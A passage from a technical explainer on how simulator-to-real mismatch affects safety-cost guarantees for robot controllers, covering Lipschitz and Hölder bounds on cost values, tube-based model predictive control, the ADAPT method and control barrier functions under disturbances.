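Five Lipschitz constants determine the standard bound. The last column of the table gives their values for a robot that steers towards the centre of a lane. The robot's state $s$ is its offset from the centre, its safety cost is $|s|$, and its action $a$ is a sideways speed. Its next state is $s'=s+0.1a$, and its policy is $a=-ks$ for some gain $k$.

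| Constant | What it limits | Lane robot |
|---|---|---|
| $L_c$ | Change in cost per unit change in state, at the same action | 1 |
| $L_{ca}$ | Change in cost per unit change in action, at the same state | 0 |
| $L_P$ | Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions, per unit change in state | 1 |
| $L_A$ | The same distance, per unit change in action | 0.1 |
| $L_\pi$ | Change in the policy's action per unit change in state | $k$ |

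If the policy is random, $L_\pi$ limits the Wasserstein distance between its action distributions.

The proof uses the Bellman equation, by which the cost value of a state is the expected cost now plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost value of the next state:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]\Big].$$

Start with $V_0=0$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application shrinks the remaining error by a factor of $\gamma$, so for bounded costs the functions $V_n$ converge to $V$. Suppose $V_n$ has Lipschitz constant $L_n$, and compare two states one unit apart. The policy's actions there differ by at most $L_\pi$ on average, so the immediate costs differ by at most $L_c+L_\pi L_{ca}$. The next-state distributions are at most $\Lambda=L_P+L_\pi L_A$ apart, so the averages of $V_n$ differ by at most $\Lambda L_n$.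 Therefore

$$L_{n+1}\le (L_c+L_\pi L_{ca})+\gamma\Lambda L_n.$$

Starting from $L_0=0$, this adds up a geometric series. If $\gamma\Lambda<1$ the series converges, and $V$ has the constant

$$L=\frac{L_c+L_\pi L_{ca}}{1-\gamma(L_P+L_\pi L_A)}.$$

Many published versions leave out the policy's Lipschitz constant because they concern the best achievable value. *DeepMDP* (2019) and Asadi and colleagues give the constant for that value as $L_c/(1-\gamma L_P)$, though they state it for rewards. The policy's constant isn't needed because the best value over all actions can't change by more than the value of the action that changes most, however abruptly the best policy switches between actions.

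This exemption doesn't apply to a safety cost, since the policy maximises reward and only keeps the cost within a budget. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left when it starts left of the centre line and on the right otherwise. Both routes earn the same reward, but the right-hand one scrapes a shelf. The safety cost then jumps at the centre line, even though the best reward is continuous there. If a designer takes the shorter formula from a paper on optimal values and uses it for a safety cost, the constant may be far too small.

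### Policies that react sharply

The braking robot's controller has no finite $L_\pi$, because it applies either no force or 2 newtons, depending on whether the wall is more than 270 mm away. Suppose two simulated robots start 269.5 mm and 270.5 mm from the wall, both moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The first brakes immediately, stops 19.5 mm from the wall and accumulates a discounted cost of about 0.15. The second coasts 100 mm in a tenth of a second before braking, so it hits the wall and accumulates a cost of about 6.9. The cost and the dynamics are both smooth until contact, so the jump comes from the policy. A controller that increased the force gradually would remove the jump.

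In the lane robot example, the gain $k$ sets the policy's sharpness. The formula gives $\Lambda=1+0.1k$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the condition fails for any gain above about 0.1. But substituting the policy into the dynamics gives $s'=(1-0.1k)s$. At $k=1$ the offset shrinks by 10% per step, so the true closed-loop constant is 0.9, while the formula gives 1.1. The formula's value is higher because it adds the sizes of the state's direct effect and its effect through the policy, ignoring their signs. If the policy's sign were reversed, the same gain would push nearby states apart.

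So it is better to measure $\Lambda$ on the closed loop, with the policy choosing the action at each state. $\Lambda$ is then the largest Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions per unit of distance between the current states. The proof works unchanged with this smaller number. Sharp policies still get a penalty, but only when they push states further apart. For example, at gains above 20 the lane robot overshoots the centre by more than its original offset, and $\Lambda$ exceeds 1.

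### What the constant does to the bound

The central bound is the product of the Lipschitz constant $L$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and the mismatch. The table uses $\gamma=0.99$, a cost slope of 1 and a mismatch of at most 0.001 at every state and action.

| Closed-loop constant $\Lambda$ | Constant of the cost value | Largest added cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.91 |
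| 1.0 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 1.005 | 198 | 19.6 |
| 1.01 | 10,000 | 990 |
| above 1.0101 | no bound | no bound |

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound gives no information at $\Lambda=1.01$. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* calls $\gamma\Lambda<1$ a mild requirement, though its $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics alone. That description seems fair for a discount factor of 0.5, but at 0.99 the condition requires that the closed loop stretch distances by no more than about 1% per step. A controller that steadily damps errors can meet this condition, but a walking robot that tips further once it starts to tip does not, at least near the point of falling.

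The choice of distance also affects the result. For example, two coupled errors that follow $x'=0.9x+v$ and $v'=0.9v$ both die out, but $\Lambda$ is about 1.53 in Euclidean distance because an error in $v$ feeds directly into $x$. Weighting errors in $v$ ten times as heavily lowers $\Lambda$ to 0.95 and gives the cost value a Lipschitz constant of 17. Any mismatch in $v$ then also counts ten times as much, but this is usually worth accepting when the alternative is no bound.

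For runs of fixed length, the geometric series has finitely many terms, so its sum is finite. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) gives the sum for a fixed number of value-iteration steps. With $\Lambda=1.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the sum is about 790 after 50 steps and 57,000 after 100, so a finite horizon keeps the bound useful only for short tasks.

### A system that doubles small errors

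When $\gamma\Lambda$ exceeds 1, the cost value may have no Lipschitz constant at all, even if the cost and the dynamics are both Lipschitz. Take a state $x$ between 0 and 1 that moves to $f(x)=\min(2x,1)$, with safety cost $x$ and $\gamma=0.9$. At 0 the system stays where it is and costs nothing. From $2^{-20}$, slightly less than a millionth, it doubles for 20 steps, reaches 1 and stays there. Its cost value is

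$$V(2^{-20})=\sum_{t=0}^{19}0.9^t\,2^{t-20}+\sum_{t=20}^{\infty}0.9^t\approx0.15+1.22=1.37,$$

out of a maximum of 10. Any Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 1.4 million to cover this pair of states, and pairs closer to 0 need larger ones without limit.

Now let the target system move from $x$ to $\min(2x+2^{-20},\,1)$, so that it differs from the source by at most a millionth at every state. A run that starts at 0 has a safety cost of 0 on the source and 1.37 on the target. With a budget of 1, the designer, using the source as a simulator, would have certified a controller that is unsafe on the target.

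The cost value does approach 0 as $x$ does, but very slowly. At $x=2^{-n}$ it equals $11.25\times0.9^n-1.25\times2^{-n}$, so halving the displacement lowers the cost by only about 10%. Mathematicians describe such functions as Hölder continuous, which means that for some constant $A$ and some exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$|V(x)-V(y)|\le A\,|x-y|^{\beta}.$$

Here the exponent is $\beta=\log_2(1/\gamma)\approx0.152$. A displacement $d$ doubles at each step, so it takes $\log_2(1/d)$ steps to grow to full size. By then, discounting has multiplied the cost by $\gamma^{\log_2(1/d)}=d^\beta$. Halving the extra cost therefore requires a displacement about 96 times smaller. At $\gamma=0.99$ the exponent is 0.0145, and a run from $2^{-20}$ has a cost of 83 out of a possible 100.

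*On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) gives the general rule. It considers a fixed policy on a bounded state space and assumes that the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most $\Lambda$ per step on average. For Lipschitz rewards or costs, the value is Lipschitz if $\Lambda<1/\gamma$ and Hölder continuous with exponent $\ln(1/\gamma)/\ln\Lambda$ if $\Lambda>1/\gamma$. If $\Lambda=1/\gamma$, the value is Hölder continuous with any exponent below 1. The paper also shows that a continuous-time version of the doubling system attains its bound exactly, so improving the bound requires more information about the system.

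A Hölder constant still gives a transfer bound, with $A\,w^\beta$ in place of $L\,w$, where $w$ is the largest mismatch. For the doubling system, the formula in Harder and Peitz gives $A\approx11.8$. At a mismatch of $2^{-20}$, the bound allows the cost to rise by 12.9, which is more than the maximum of 10. The bound guarantees an increase of at most 1 only if the mismatch is below $5\times10^{-14}$.

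The future cost can fail to be Lipschitz even when the immediate cost is flat around the starting point. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, show this with the same doubling map. Their reward is 0 for every $x$ up to one half and $x^\beta-\gamma f(x)^\beta$ above that. The value is then $x^\beta$, which is infinitely steep at 0. If we read the reward as a safety cost, states near the start incur no cost themselves, and the steepness comes entirely from the states the system reaches later.

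The same growth makes the cost sensitive to changes in the policy. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) studies the total cost as a function of a deterministic policy's parameters. When nearby runs separate at a long-run exponential rate $\lambda$ greater than $\ln(1/\gamma)$, this function has Hölder exponent $\ln(1/\gamma)/\lambda$, the same as above with $\lambda$ in place of $\ln\Lambda$. In one of the paper's examples, a linear policy with a single parameter, the total cost fluctuates sharply within a tiny interval of that parameter. Slightly retuning such a controller after certifying it may therefore change its safety cost substantially.

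### Collisions and contact

The usual fix for a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at contact is to replace it with a ramp like the braking robot's. The ramp is never below the contact cost, so a policy that keeps the ramp cost within budget also keeps the expected discounted time in contact within budget.

Widening the ramp lowers the bound but makes the robot stop farther from the wall. With the 20 mm ramp, the uniform bound for the creeping robot was 4.5, above the budget of 1. A 100 mm ramp has a slope of 0.01 per millimetre, which reduces the constant to 0.1 and the bound to 0.9, so the guarantee holds. However, a robot parked 20 mm from the wall now incurs a cost of 0.8 at every step, so the policy must stop about 100 mm away. A wider ramp won't help if the task requires the robot to get closer.

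Jumps in the dynamics are harder to remove. Suppose a ball approaches a wall at 1 metre per second and rebounds at half its speed. If two such balls are slightly apart, one may hit the wall just before the end of a time step and the other just after. Their velocities at the end of the step can then differ by 1.5 metres per second however close together they are, so $L_P$ is infinite. One step later both have bounced and they are close together again, but the one-step constant doesn't reflect that. The problem is worse for a legged robot whose foot either catches the edge of a stair or misses it, because the two runs never come back together.

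Simulators often replace hard contact with a stiff spring, which makes $L_P$ finite but large. This is legitimate under the version of the bound with $\hat L$, which requires only the source's cost value to be Lipschitz. But if the real contact is hard, the error from softening it becomes part of the mismatch and is largest near the wall.

### How noise smooths the expected cost

Random disturbances can give the cost value a finite constant even when the closed loop drives states apart. Suppose that states one unit apart have next-state distributions whose total variation distance is at most $K$. The cost value lies between 0 and $V_{\max}=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so its average over the next state changes by at most $KV_{\max}$ per unit, however steep it is. If $\bar L_c$ is the slope of the immediate cost under the policy, the Bellman equation gives

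$$L\le \bar L_c+\gamma K V_{\max},$$

with no condition on $\gamma\Lambda$. *An Accelerated Fitted Value Iteration Algorithm for MDPs* (2019) derives a constant of this kind for finite-horizon problems.

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, centered on the noiseless next state, then $K=\Lambda/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Adding noise with $\sigma=0.01$ to the doubling system and clipping the state to $[0,1]$ gives a constant of about 720. If both the source and the target have this noise, a mismatch of $10^{-6}$ can add at most 0.0065 to the cost.

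The system is still unsafe with noise. The noise pushes the state away from 0 within a step or two, the doubling then moves it further away, and by a rough calculation the cost value at 0 rises from 0 to about 4. The source cost now reflects the danger, which it didn't in the noiseless simulator.

A designer also cannot get a useful bound by adding noise only to the simulator. The added noise creates a mismatch of about $0.8\sigma$, while the constant is about $7.2/\sigma$, so $\sigma$ cancels. The bound allows a cost increase of about 52 at any noise level, on a system whose maximum cost is 10.

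Harder and Peitz prove a related result for Gaussian noise that enters before the dynamics act. If the reward is bounded and differentiable, the value is differentiable even if the dynamics are discontinuous, as they can be with contact. For example, if a robot's foot lands with a few millimetres of random error, the probability that it catches the stair varies smoothly with the intended position, even though each attempt either catches it or doesn't.

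Noise also helps with collision indicators. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that the probability of ever reaching a set of states is Lipschitz in the starting state, with the same constant as the dynamics have in total variation, even without discounting. Suppose a robot has positional noise of 5 mm per step and a closed loop that doesn't stretch distances. While it is clear of the wall, moving it by 1 mm changes its probability of ever colliding by at most 8 percentage points. The argument requires nearby states to offer similar actions, so a fixed policy must not switch abruptly.

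At the wall, the probability still jumps to 1, so the Wasserstein bound doesn't apply directly. A total variation bound works there if both systems have the same noise, because a steady 1 mm error then produces a total variation distance of only 0.08 per step.

### Robust cost values

Wang and Blanchet recover a Lipschitz constant in another way, by changing the value function instead of the system. Their robust value is the value when, at every step, an adversary replaces the next-state distribution with the worst one within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of it. They prove that, under Lipschitz and growth conditions, this robust value is locally Lipschitz for every positive $\delta$, even when the ordinary value is not.

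The reason is that nearby states give the adversary nearly the same options. If the next-state distributions of two states are $\rho$ apart, every distribution within $\delta$ of the first is within $\delta+\rho$ of the second. It remains to show that widening the radius from $\delta$ to $\delta+\rho$ gains the adversary little. Take its best choice at the wider radius and mix it with the original distribution, giving the choice a weight of $\delta/(\delta+\rho)$. The mixture lies within $\delta$, and its average differs from that of the best choice by at most $V_{\max}\,\rho/\delta$. The robust value therefore has a constant of at most

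$$\bar L_c+\frac{\Lambda V_{\max}}{\delta}.$$

Wang and Blanchet state their theorem for the best achievable value with non-negative rewards and use a duality argument that covers more general distances. The theorem extends to the bounded safety cost of a fixed policy if we treat the closed loop as a system with one action and define the reward as $c_{\max}-c$. For the doubling system, the constant is at most $1+20/\delta$. In the worst case, the state immediately moves $\delta$ away from 0, so a much smaller initial displacement has little effect.

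The kind of robustness matters. An adversary limited by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on ratios of probabilities, can't move a deterministic next state at all, so the robust value equals the ordinary one and is just as steep.

For transfer, the robust cost itself is more useful than its Lipschitz constant. If $\delta$ is at least the largest mismatch, the adversary could have chosen the target system, so the robust cost is an upper bound on the target cost. In the doubling example with $\delta=2^{-20}$, the robust cost at 0 is 1.37, which equals the target cost, while the Hölder bound is 12.9.

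### Finding the constant of a neural network

In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the dynamics or the cost value may be too. There are three common ways to estimate a network's Lipschitz constant.

The simplest way to bound a neural network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. Asadi and colleagues prove that the composition of two functions has a constant no larger than the product of their constants. A linear layer's constant in Euclidean distance is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the common ReLU activation $\max(z,0)$ has constant 1. The product is quick to compute and is always an upper bound.

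It can be extremely loose. Two ReLU units are enough to build a ramp,

$$\max(x,0)-\max(x-1,0),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its constant is 1. Its two layers have weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, and the product is 2. Feeding the ramp's output through nine more copies leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to 1,024. If the ramp were the lane robot's policy, the formula would put $\Lambda$ at about 103 instead of 1.1, and the transfer bound would disappear because of how somebody wrote the network down.

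Semidefinite bounds treat the layers together. When the input of a ReLU changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. The method assigns a weight to this constraint for each unit and searches for weights that prove an upper bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices that computers can solve reliably. For the single ramp, the bound is exactly 1, because the contributions of the two units have opposite signs. The matrices grow with the number of units, so large networks take a lot of computation.

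These bounds can be loose too. The network $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)$ returns $x$, so its constant is 1. Only one unit is active at a time, but the separate constraints allow both to be active at once, so no method that uses only those constraints can prove a bound below 2. An exact calculation has to work out which combinations of active units can occur, and $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ combinations.

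The third way is to sample states and take the steepest slope found, which can be smaller than the true constant but never larger. Suppose a network's output is flat along a metre of floor except for a steep rise 1 mm wide. A thousand slope measurements at random points have a 37% chance of all missing the rise, in which case the designer would conclude that the constant is 0. A margin computed from a sampled constant therefore carries no guarantee. Sampling can still show that a claimed constant is too small, and the gap between a sampled value and a proven bound limits how loose the bound can be.

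For a network that has learned the cost value, even the exact constant isn't enough. Harder and Peitz point out that learning methods take derivatives of such networks without difficulty, since the networks are differentiable by design, while the true value may not be. If the network is within $\varepsilon$ of the source's cost value at every state and has constant $L_{\text{net}}$, the transfer bound becomes

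$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le C_{\hat p}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(L_{\text{net}}\,w+2\varepsilon\big).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a network error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ adds almost 2 to the bound. Where the cost value jumps, a continuous network must be wrong by at least half the height of the jump. The braking robot's cost value jumps by nearly 7 at the 270 mm threshold, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3.4 there, however well the network is trained.

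## What can be promised when a limit must never be crossed?

A controller can have a low expected cost and still violate the limit. A robot that skids a metre once in a thousand steps, on average, can stay well within a budget for expected cost. Yet it has a 63% chance of skidding at least once over 1,000 steps, and a single skid next to a stairwell is enough to make it fall.

Discounting also gives late violations less weight. If each unsafe step costs 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the robot's bound of 0.09 on expected discounted cost still allows a 26% chance of a violation at step 10, and it allows a certain violation at any one step from step 23 on.

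A designer can make any of three stronger promises: that the real trajectory stays within a known distance of the simulated one, that the state never leaves a set slightly larger than the safe set, or that the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps rises by at most a known amount.

### How far two trajectories can drift apart

Let $\hat f$ be the closed loop of the source system, so that the simulated state moves from $\hat x_t$ to $\hat f(\hat x_t)$, and let $f$ be the closed loop of the target. Suppose that from any common state the two next states are at most $\delta$ apart, and that $\hat f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Both runs start at the same point. If $e_t$ is the gap between them after $t$ steps, the next gap has two parts:

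$$e_{t+1}\;\le\;\underbrace{\|f(x_t)-\hat f(x_t)\|}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{\|\hat f(x_t)-\hat f(\hat x_t)\|}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}\;\le\;\delta+L\,e_t.$$

Starting from $e_0=0$ and applying this repeatedly gives

$$e_t\;\le\;\delta\,(1+L+\dots+L^{t-1})\;=\;\delta\,\frac{L^t-1}{L-1}.$$

For $L=1$ the sum is $\delta t$. For $L<1$ it never exceeds $\delta/(1-L)$. The table shows the bound for a mismatch of $\delta=0.01$.

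| Lipschitz constant $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The simulator is equally accurate in all three rows. What differs is whether the closed loop shrinks old errors or stretches them.

Asadi and colleagues prove this bound for random systems that follow a fixed sequence of actions, with the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of states in place of the gap. The bound holds with either system's Lipschitz constant, so they use the smaller one. They also show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models.

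The version that uses the Wasserstein distance isn't a hard guarantee when the dynamics are random, because that distance is an average. The skidding robot differs from its simulation by an average of 1 mm per step, but a run in which it skids is off by a metre. To promise that a trajectory never strays, the designer needs a limit on the error at every step.

The norm also has to cover the whole state. Because the two braking robots' speeds drifted apart, the distance between them grew faster than $L=1$ would allow for position alone.

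### Tubes and tightened constraints

Feedback can bring $L$ below 1. The lane robot follows $s'=s+0.1a$, where $s$ is its offset and $a$ is its sideways speed. In simulation, it follows a planned path $z_t$ using planned actions $v_t$. The real road adds a drift $w_t$ of at most 10 mm to its offset at every step. If the robot only replays the planned actions, the drift accumulates and can put it half a metre off the path after 50 steps.

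Suppose instead that it corrects for its distance from the path, using $a_t=v_t-k(x_t-z_t)$. The error then follows

$$e_{t+1}=(1-0.1k)\,e_t+w_t.$$

With $k=1$, each step removes 10% of the old error, so the robot never strays more than $0.01/0.1=0.1$ m from the path. Control theorists call the region within that distance of the path a tube.

The designer can now check the constraints on the plan alone, after tightening them by the width of the tube. If the lane's edge is 1.5 m from the centre, a plan that stays within 1.4 m keeps the real robot inside the lane. The designer must also tighten the limits on the actions, because the correction can reach $k\times0.1=0.1$ m/s. A robot with a top sideways speed of 0.5 m/s can therefore plan to use only 0.4 m/s. No choice of gain removes this reserve, since cancelling a drift of 10 mm every tenth of a second takes 0.1 m/s.

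*A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives the same construction in continuous time. Model predictive control, or MPC, plans several steps ahead with a model, executes the first part of the plan and then plans again from the new state. The tutorial adds the tube's size $s$ to the model as an extra variable that starts at zero and follows

$$\dot s=-\rho s+\bar w,$$

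where $\rho$ is the rate at which feedback shrinks errors and $\bar w$ is the worst effect of the disturbance. A constraint $g(z)\le0$ becomes $g(z)+c\,s\le0$, where $c$ is the constraint's Lipschitz constant. Since the tube starts narrow, the early part of each plan loses less room. The lane robot's tube is only 41 mm wide on each side after five steps.

Replanning alone often keeps a robot close to its path, and according to the tutorial, most practical MPC systems rely on it. But it can fail when the plan runs along the edge of a constraint. If a disturbance pushes the robot over that edge, the optimisation has no feasible solution from the new state, and the controller has no orderly way to recover. The tutorial says an earlier controller worked on a real robot without an explicit robust design because its designers had tuned the distance between the planned path and the obstacles well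 enough to absorb the disturbances. In effect, they had tightened the constraints by hand.

For a linear system with several coordinates, the cross-section of the tube is the set of all possible sums of this period's drift, last period's drift after one step of feedback, the drift before that after two steps, and so on without end. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) computes the first $N$ terms exactly and covers the rest with a ball, which gives a formula for tightening each constraint. For the lane robot, the first 20 terms account for 88 mm and the ball for the remaining 12 mm.

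*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies a tube to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, a robot that has to balance, with a disturbance of up to 0.075 volts on the motor input. The tube's size follows $\delta_{i+1}=0.815\,\delta_i+\delta_1$, so it settles at 5.4 times the one-step error. The factor of 0.815 is worth checking before reusing the design, because the paper's matrix condition shrinks the *squared* distance by that factor, and the distance itself only by $\sqrt{0.815}\approx0.90$. With a factor of 0.90, the tube would settle at 10.3 times the one-step error, almost twice as wide.

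So far the drift has had the same limit everywhere. If it depends on the state, a robot that leaves its path may meet a different drift there, which widens the tube further. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) accounts for this by subtracting the drift's Lipschitz constant from the rate at which feedback shrinks errors. If feedback shrinks errors at a rate of 1 per second and the Lipschitz constant is 0.5, the tube is twice as wide as under a constant drift of the same size. If the Lipschitz constant exceeds 1, the tube grows without limit.

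### ADAPT: tracking a simulated run

*ADAPT* (Harrison, Garg and colleagues, 2017) combines a learned policy with a tube for zero-shot transfer. The method trains a neural-network policy in the source simulator by ordinary reinforcement learning. Before deployment, it runs the policy in the simulator from the robot's actual starting state and records the states and actions. On the target system, an MPC controller tracks this recording by choosing, at each step, the actions that minimise the squared deviations from it over a short horizon.

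The network therefore never acts on the target. If it switches abruptly between actions, as the braking robot's controller does at 270 mm, the switch happens once, in the simulator, and becomes part of the recording. A small displacement on the real system can't trigger a different action.

Harrison and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box, which makes it hard to plan with, so the tracking controller uses a simpler approximate model. The target's next state may differ from the simulator's by any amount in a bounded set $\mathcal W$, and the simulator's may differ from the approximate model's by any amount in a bounded set $\mathcal D$. The difference between the target's next state and the approximate model's therefore lies in $\mathcal W+\mathcal D$, the set of all sums of one element from each.

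If the errors are bounded and the simulator dynamics are smooth, every trajectory on the target provably stays in a tube around the recorded one. The proof extends a 2011 theorem by Mayne and colleagues on tube-based MPC by enlarging its disturbance set to $\mathcal W+\mathcal D$. It also requires that the tracking controller never run out of control authority, so the method can restrict the policy's states and actions during training to keep some in reserve.

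The theorem can't be used directly to guarantee that the robot avoids obstacles, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledge. It defines the tube as the set of states from which the remaining tracking cost is below some level, and it doesn't give a width in metres. The real trajectory stays near the recorded one, but the designer can't tell from the theorem how far to keep the plan from obstacles.

They also bound the loss of reward over $T$ steps by a constant times $T\sqrt{\|\mathcal W+\mathcal D\|}$, where $\|\mathcal W+\mathcal D\|$ is the size of the largest possible error. Because of the square root, halving the bound takes a model four times as accurate. The reward must be Lipschitz, because a robot rewarded only at an exact spot can track the recording closely and still earn nothing.

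The experiments measured task cost on a simulated car and a simulated two-link arm. The car had to drive to a target point, and Harrison and colleagues altered its dynamics with random hills, a steady bias in the controls, random noise in the state or an error in the steering response. Copying the policy directly cost 1.5 to 5 times as much as using ADAPT, whose cost mostly stayed close to that of the original simulated run. On the arm, ADAPT did much better than direct copying under control errors and noise, but no better when the links had a different mass, because holding to the recorded path took extra torque.

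They also compared ADAPT with a form of domain randomisation. For parameter errors like those in training, the randomised policy did slightly better on its own, though its costs varied more. Adding ADAPT to that policy helped greatly with hills and control errors, which training had not included.

These results are evidence of good performance under mismatch, but they provide little evidence about hard limits. Violations were not counted in any experiment, and none used hardware. The car's controller penalised only position errors, whereas the theory assumes a penalty on every part of the state. The car was also trained without the restricted sets because it rarely came near its control limits.

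### From bounded deviation to usable tubes

Harrison and colleagues named explicit tubes as the natural next step, and contraction metrics can supply them. A contraction metric is a measure of distance, possibly different at each state, in which feedback brings any two nearby trajectories together at a known rate. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) uses such metrics for nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2023) compares this kind of design with two earlier neural-network designs. The neural designs took little computation to run but gave no tube for the inputs, so a designer couldn't tell how much control authority to reserve. The robust metrics gave an input tube but required a lot of computation during operation.

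A controller can also reduce the mismatch itself. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021) keeps the learned policy and adds a second controller that estimates and cancels the difference between the expected and actual dynamics. The policy then acts on a system that behaves almost like its simulator. This reduces $\delta$ in the trajectory bound, whereas a tracking controller reduces $L$.

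A fixed tube must allow for the worst disturbance at all times, and several later methods adjust the tube during operation. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) optimises the feedback along with the plan, for disturbances whose size may depend on the state and action. In *Adaptive Tube MPC*, Dey and Bhasin (2026) treat linear systems with unknown parameters and narrow the range of possible parameters as measurements arrive. The tube shrinks as the range narrows, and they prove that the constraints hold throughout. Their method also doesn't need one feedback gain that stabilises every system in the original range, which earlier methods usually assumed.

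*Dynamic Tube MPC* (2024) uses very many parallel simulations to learn how the tube changes, and its predictions improved greatly when they included recent tracking errors. But the simulations contain only the disturbances that someone put into them, so the learned tube can be relied on to contain the target system's errors only if the simulated errors were at least as large as the real ones.

*Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026) presents a controller for handling ropes and cloth, including a rope described by 66 numbers. The controller replans after every step, so it may find a better route and leave the tubes it computed earlier, which can confuse anyone checking a recorded run. The height limit still held throughout, because every new plan had to keep its whole tube within the limit.

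A tube also helps only within the region where its controller can bring the system back, and *Layered Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Robust Stabilization of Hybrid Systems* (2025) points out that a tube can be wider than that region. The paper also derives a tube for a system without low-level feedback. This tube's width grows exponentially with time, so the tube is still valid but can only be used for short plans.

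### Barrier functions under a disturbance

A robot may be safe without staying close to a planned path, as long as it stays on the right side of a line. A barrier function $h$ expresses this directly. It is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and the controller limits how fast it can fall:

$$\dot h\ge-\lambda h.$$

For instance, suppose a controller sets a robot's speed, let $h$ be the robot's distance in metres from a line on the floor, and let $\lambda=2$ per second. The robot may approach the line at up to 1 m/s from 0.5 m away and up to 0.2 m/s from 0.1 m away, and it must stop at the line. In general, $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\lambda t}$, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there.

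Now suppose that the target's velocity differs from the source's by at most $\delta$ at the same state and action. If $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of distance, the mismatch can lower $\dot h$ by at most $L_h\delta$:

$$\dot h\ge-\lambda h-L_h\delta.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at $h=-L_h\delta/\lambda$, so $h$ can't fall below that value. The safe set is no longer invariant, meaning that the state can now leave it, but the slightly larger set

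$$\Big\{x:\;h(x)\ge-\frac{L_h\,\delta}{\lambda}\Big\}$$

is. With $\lambda=2$, $L_h=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the barrier value can fall to $-0.05$. A robot whose wheels turn 0.1 m/s too fast towards the line does exactly that. It crosses the line and comes to rest 50 mm beyond it, where the controller's command to reverse at 0.1 m/s cancels the error.

A larger $\lambda$ reduces the overshoot, to 10 mm for $\lambda=10$, but lets the robot approach the line faster and stop more sharply. If the controller acts ten times a second, $\lambda$ can't exceed 10, because at that value a single step covers the whole remaining distance, and a larger value would take even the simulated robot over the line.

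The designer can restore the original set by adding a margin to the condition on the source:

$$\dot h\ge-\lambda h+L_h\delta.$$

The worst mismatch cancels the added term, so $\dot h\ge-\lambda h$ still holds on the target. For the robot, adding the term is the same as moving the line back by 50 mm. If the hardware matches the simulator perfectly, the robot stops 50 mm short of the line.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) developed the general theory for disturbances that add to the input. The work was a response to failures of barrier controllers in practice, where small sensing errors made cars cross the edges of narrow lanes and delays made flying robots collide. Engineers commonly added a buffer but could not calculate how large it should be. Kolathaya and Ames call a set input-to-state safe if some larger set is invariant and the enlargement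 shrinks to zero as the disturbance does.

Their main example shows why a small disturbance can be harmful. The system follows $\dot x=-x+x^2u$ and is safe while $x\le2$. With $u=0$ the state decays towards zero, so doing nothing is a safe policy. But if an error of 1 is added to the input at $x=2$, the state grows to infinity in 0.69 units of time. The derivation above doesn't apply because the error is multiplied by $x^2$, so no single $\delta$ limits its effect.

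They repair the controller with the term $u=-x^2$, which pushes back hardest where the input has the most influence. With $h=2-x$ and an input error $d$,

$$\dot h=x+x^4-x^2d\;\ge\;x-\tfrac14d^2,$$

because $x^4-x^2d+\tfrac14d^2$ is a square and can't be negative. For errors up to 1 the theory guarantees $x\le2.25$. Here the guarantee is cautious, since at $x=2$ the corrected system moves back towards safety at a speed of at least 14.

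### When the input is weak or acts in the wrong place

Pushing back takes control authority. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes the strength of the push depend on $h$, so that the controller can be cautious near the boundary and relaxed elsewhere. The condition for the robot at the line, with $u$ its speed away from the line, becomes

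$$u\ge-2h+\frac1{\varepsilon(h)}.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger push. With a constant $\varepsilon$, the barrier value can't fall below $-\varepsilon\delta^2/(4\lambda)$. Choosing $\varepsilon=20$ adds a push of 0.05 m/s and halves the overshoot from 50 mm to 25 mm.

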